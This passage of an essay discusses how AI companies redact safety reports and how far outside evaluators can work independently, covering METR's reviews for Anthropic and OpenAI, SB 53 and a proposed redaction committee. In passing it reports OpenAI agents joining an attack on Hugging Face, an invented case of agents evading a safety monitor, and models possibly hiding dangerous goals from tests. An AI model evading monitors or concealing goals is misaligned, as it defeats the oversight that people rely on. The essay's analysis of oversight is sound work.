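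As reported, this was an ordinary commercial embargo on papers with strategic value, whether or not they were dangerous. It was fairly mild, since outsiders would eventually see the papers. If the researchers described it correctly, the reluctance to make Gemini look bad is more worrying, because a company that hides a weakness in its product protects itself at the expense of its users.

### What former employees may say

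Employees know what their company has withheld and often why, so they could expose a dishonest excuse for secrecy more easily than anyone else. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises.

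Fear of an information hazard can't justify making former employees promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement already forbids them from revealing a dangerous method. The promise also forbids them from expressing critical opinions, even about facts that everyone knows.

A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, limits and risks (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They asked the companies to let former employees share their concerns about risk with the public.

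This request is easy to grant for general criticism but harder for technical details. If any of a thousand employees may publish a secret that alarms them, the most alarmed employee decides for everyone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. A former employee could instead say publicly that a project is reckless and give the details only to a regulator or another body that can keep them confidential. The company and the former employee would both need to trust that body's judgement.

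### The case for company secrets

In AI, a trade secret is often also an information hazard. Publishing a method that halves the cost of training a model would help careful companies, careless ones and hostile governments alike. On this view, keeping the method secret slows down people who would misuse it, so it hardly matters if the company's motive is profit.

Confidentiality can also make companies more open to inspection, because a company can show an outside evaluator more if it expects its secrets to be kept. If it expects bad publicity after every candid investigation, it may stop inviting investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, says that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some decisions during drafting and editing.

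The case against secrecy is that people outside a company also need information about its models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece, complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing anything about its safety tests. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that describes a model's tests. Outside experts can find mistakes in such tests. If a model can help people make biological weapons, officials and biosecurity specialists also need to know early enough to prepare.

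Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who had reviewed Conjecture's rules, argued more broadly in a 2023 forum post that sharing information about what language models can and can't do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may also attract more investment. His argument works best for models that people can already use. Competitors can test such a model themselves, so silence mostly keeps the public uninformed. Announcing what an unreleased model can do is riskier, because it may show competitors that something they thought impossible can be done.

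A reader of the Transformer piece replied that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra and wanted practical ways to share test results without leaking secrets to other laboratories or hostile states. One approach is to separate the evidence that a product is safe from the details of how it is made. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this to medicine, where drug companies keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish their trial plans and data on side effects. An AI company could similarly publish how often its safeguards fail without explaining how it trained the model.

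A person with knowledge of past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, October 2026). Somebody then has to decide whether protecting the property or assessing the risk matters more, and the company has an interest in that decision.

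### A duty to describe redactions

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

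A disclosed redaction is better than a silent deletion because readers know that something is missing. A developer also can't use "safety" as a general label when the law lists trade secrets as a separate reason. A court or regulator can check the stored text later, so a false justification carries some risk.

But the developer both makes the redactions and writes the justifications, and readers have nothing to compare them with. The law also does not help with facts the developer never put in the document, because there is no redaction to justify.

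### An outsider who reads the full text

A company that redacts a report can let an outsider read the full version and tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions will contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received the full text and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praised the arrangement as a way to publish such reports without leaking sensitive information. The post also suggested that it helps answer people who ask what would happen if companies lied about their safety tests.

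Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked four questions about the redactions:

1. What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Do the reasons it gave fit the material?
3. Did it balance its own interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
4. Did any of the missing material affect the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

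Anthropic had removed five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, it concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

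Only someone who had seen the missing text could have made these small corrections. The reviewers were also willing to disagree with Anthropic on larger matters. They agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but they were unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests. Their criticism of the argument makes their approval of the redactions more believable.

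Anthropic had also privately given METR information that was left out of the report entirely, and the reviewers did not assess whether each item should have been included, which is an important gap in their review. For example, the report described a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told the reviewers that the test had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made them slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. Anthropic's report had no redaction to alert readers to the problem, and they learned of it only because the reviewers mentioned it.

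### A committee, a form and a public log

Outside reviewers can judge a company's redactions only if the company invites them. In July 2026, Navaie proposed a fixed procedure for AI safety research, so that "infohazard" does not become "a cover for selective opacity". The procedure starts with four levels of release.

| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, evaluation methods and overall results, with data as far as the law permits |
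| L1: redacted | A public version without material such as dangerous prompts or attack details |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only for vetted researchers who accept conditions |
| L3: delayed | A notice that the material exists and why it is restricted, with release later |

A committee of at least three people must approve any restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert on the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. But if the research is claimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, the company must name an outside reviewer. Research that a company uses to justify releasing a model needs a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

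Suppose a company has built a monitor, a program that reads what AI agents are doing and raises an alarm if they try to hide something. The monitor catches 960 of 1,000 staged attempts to evade it. The company wants to publish this result but withhold the 40 successful attempts, because people could copy them. A committee has to complete and sign a five-part form. Its members are the head of the study, a university safety researcher and a security specialist from another firm.

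| Part of the form | The committee's answer in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how and on what scale | Someone who has taken over a firm's agents could use the attempts to avoid detection at any of the 30 firms that run the monitor |
| How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do | Plausible, because copying takes little skill; serious for those firms until the company repairs the monitor |
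| Whether a smaller restriction would be enough | Yes: remove the wording of the 40 attempts and keep the results |
| Level of release | L1 for the paper and L2 for the attempts |
| When to reconsider | In six months, or as soon as a repaired monitor catches the attempts |

The third answer prevents the company from hiding too much. Suppose that 30 of the 40 successful attempts used the same trick, which appeared in only 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The monitor would then have caught 40% of the attempts that used the trick and 99% of the others. If the company removed this breakdown along with the wording, readers would see only the reassuring overall catch rate of 96%. The committee can publish the breakdown without explaining the trick.

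The company then adds an entry to a public log, listing the level of release, the type of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the committee members who signed. If six months pass without action, an outside researcher can challenge the restriction. A new committee reviews it, and at least half of its members (two in a committee of three) must have had no part in the first decision.

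Conjecture had left most secrecy decisions to one coordinator and did not require anyone to record the reasons. Navaie would require named people to answer for each restriction and set a date for reconsidering it. A log of these restrictions might alert a rival to an interesting result, but a broad description such as "test prompts" reveals little.

The form has no place to record the benefits of publication or how soon others would find the same thing, although both affect whether withholding is worthwhile. Navaie also does not specify who chooses the other committee members or how they vote. If the lead researcher picks two friends, the three signatures provide little independent review.

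Navaie means the four levels to cover trade secrets as well as hazards, but the form has questions only about misuse. Suppose the company also wants to conceal how much the monitor costs to run. The committee can't honestly name anyone who would do harm with the figure, and it is supposed to refuse any restriction whose form is incomplete, so the company would be tempted to invent a threat. A separate form for commercial secrets would let it give the real reason.

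To catch companies that fill in the form dishonestly, Navaie wants journals and funders to check randomly chosen papers. If they checked 10% of papers, a company that published 15 with false justifications would have a 79% chance of having at least one examined. Without access to the withheld material, however, the checkers could confirm only that the paperwork was complete.

Nobody has tried the full procedure, and Navaie calls it a proposal that still needs testing. A company that adopts it alone takes on extra work while its competitors do not, so he expects that journals, funders or regulators will have to require it. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was tiny and one person classified the papers, but the result suggests that researchers would have to change their habits considerably.

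### Evaluators inside the company

A review of papers misses much of what outsiders need to know about a company, such as how it monitors its own AI agents. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend placing independent evaluators inside companies with nearly the same access as employees. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about.

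A company can disclose nothing about such a visit, only the fact that it took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report. Disclosing only that the visit took place may be worse than disclosing nothing, because the company can advertise that outsiders have inspected it without revealing that they were alarmed. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months. The company would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would control everything else and would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

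The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was similar, but with a broader right to redact. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July 2026 but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

The investigators could describe the general terms of their access, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. To alert readers to important redactions, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, "except where explicitly noted". If OpenAI removed something important and the two sides agreed on how to describe the gap, the description would appear in the text. If they couldn't agree, the opening statement would have to change.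 Either way, readers would learn that something important was missing, though not necessarily what it was.

The redactions show how trade secrets and evidence can overlap. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, which were direct evidence of why the agents joined the attack. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This preserved most of the meaning, but outsiders can't check the paraphrases against the originals.

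OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They made these edits themselves and stood by their conclusions. But emphasis may influence a reader more than a missing number does, and the opening statement covers only redactions. The investigators could have published a list of the main changes they made at OpenAI's request.

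One reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and favoured a law requiring such access after serious incidents. Sato, who works at METR, defended company review of an earlier report involving OpenAI. He listed what was removed, including some longer extracts of a model's reasoning, and said this had not affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought such a review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight. His defence would not apply to a report that governments or the public relied on in place of regulation.

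### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

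The companies reportedly feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring any evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The ban would make leaks less likely but would also prevent evaluators from directly comparing the companies' safeguards.

Over 100 researchers and others had already published their own terms in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The signatories accepted redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, if the redaction process had a time limit. The table compares their terms with what the companies told Reuters.

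| Position | Who controls the conclusions | What the company may do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for evaluators it has worked with before | The evaluators | Evaluators decide what to publish |
| Anthropic, for new evaluators | Anthropic has a right of approval | Comment on the report and approve it |
| OpenAI | The evaluators | Redact confidential information; evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions |
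| AI Evaluator Forum | The evaluators | Redact for a limited time, on the listed grounds only |

A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it. A company that can redact only trade secrets could not remove the sentence "the company's monitoring is weak", but a company with a right of approval could block the whole report. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports and find serious problems in half of them. If the companies approve all ten favourable reports but only two of the others, one in six published reports will describe serious problems.

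Anthropic told Reuters that it kept the right of approval while new evaluators learned how its models work and the two sides built a working relationship. New evaluators may well misunderstand a complicated system, but the company could correct their mistakes without a veto, by commenting on the draft and publishing a reply. A veto also damages new evaluators' credibility most, because outsiders have the least reason to trust them.

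OpenAI's position is close to the letter's, but much depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines everything an evaluator sees on site as confidential, the right to redact becomes nearly as broad as a right to approve publication. The letter's list of permitted grounds is one remedy, and another is to let a third party settle disagreements, as Navaie's second committee would.

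Even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom may hesitate to offend the company, because companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided relationship in which evaluators had no uniform rules and faced possible conflicts of interest. To reduce this pressure, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations that could publish their disagreements, which would limit the damage done by one timid evaluator.

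Law could reduce this dependence by making evaluation compulsory. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 does require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, though the developers still choose the auditor.

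Government evaluators with a legal right of access would not need a company's goodwill, but they could come under political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's influence over the US government's AI evaluation centre was raising concerns about independence. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may be as reluctant as the companies to publish bad news about them, so the case for having several evaluators also applies to public ones.
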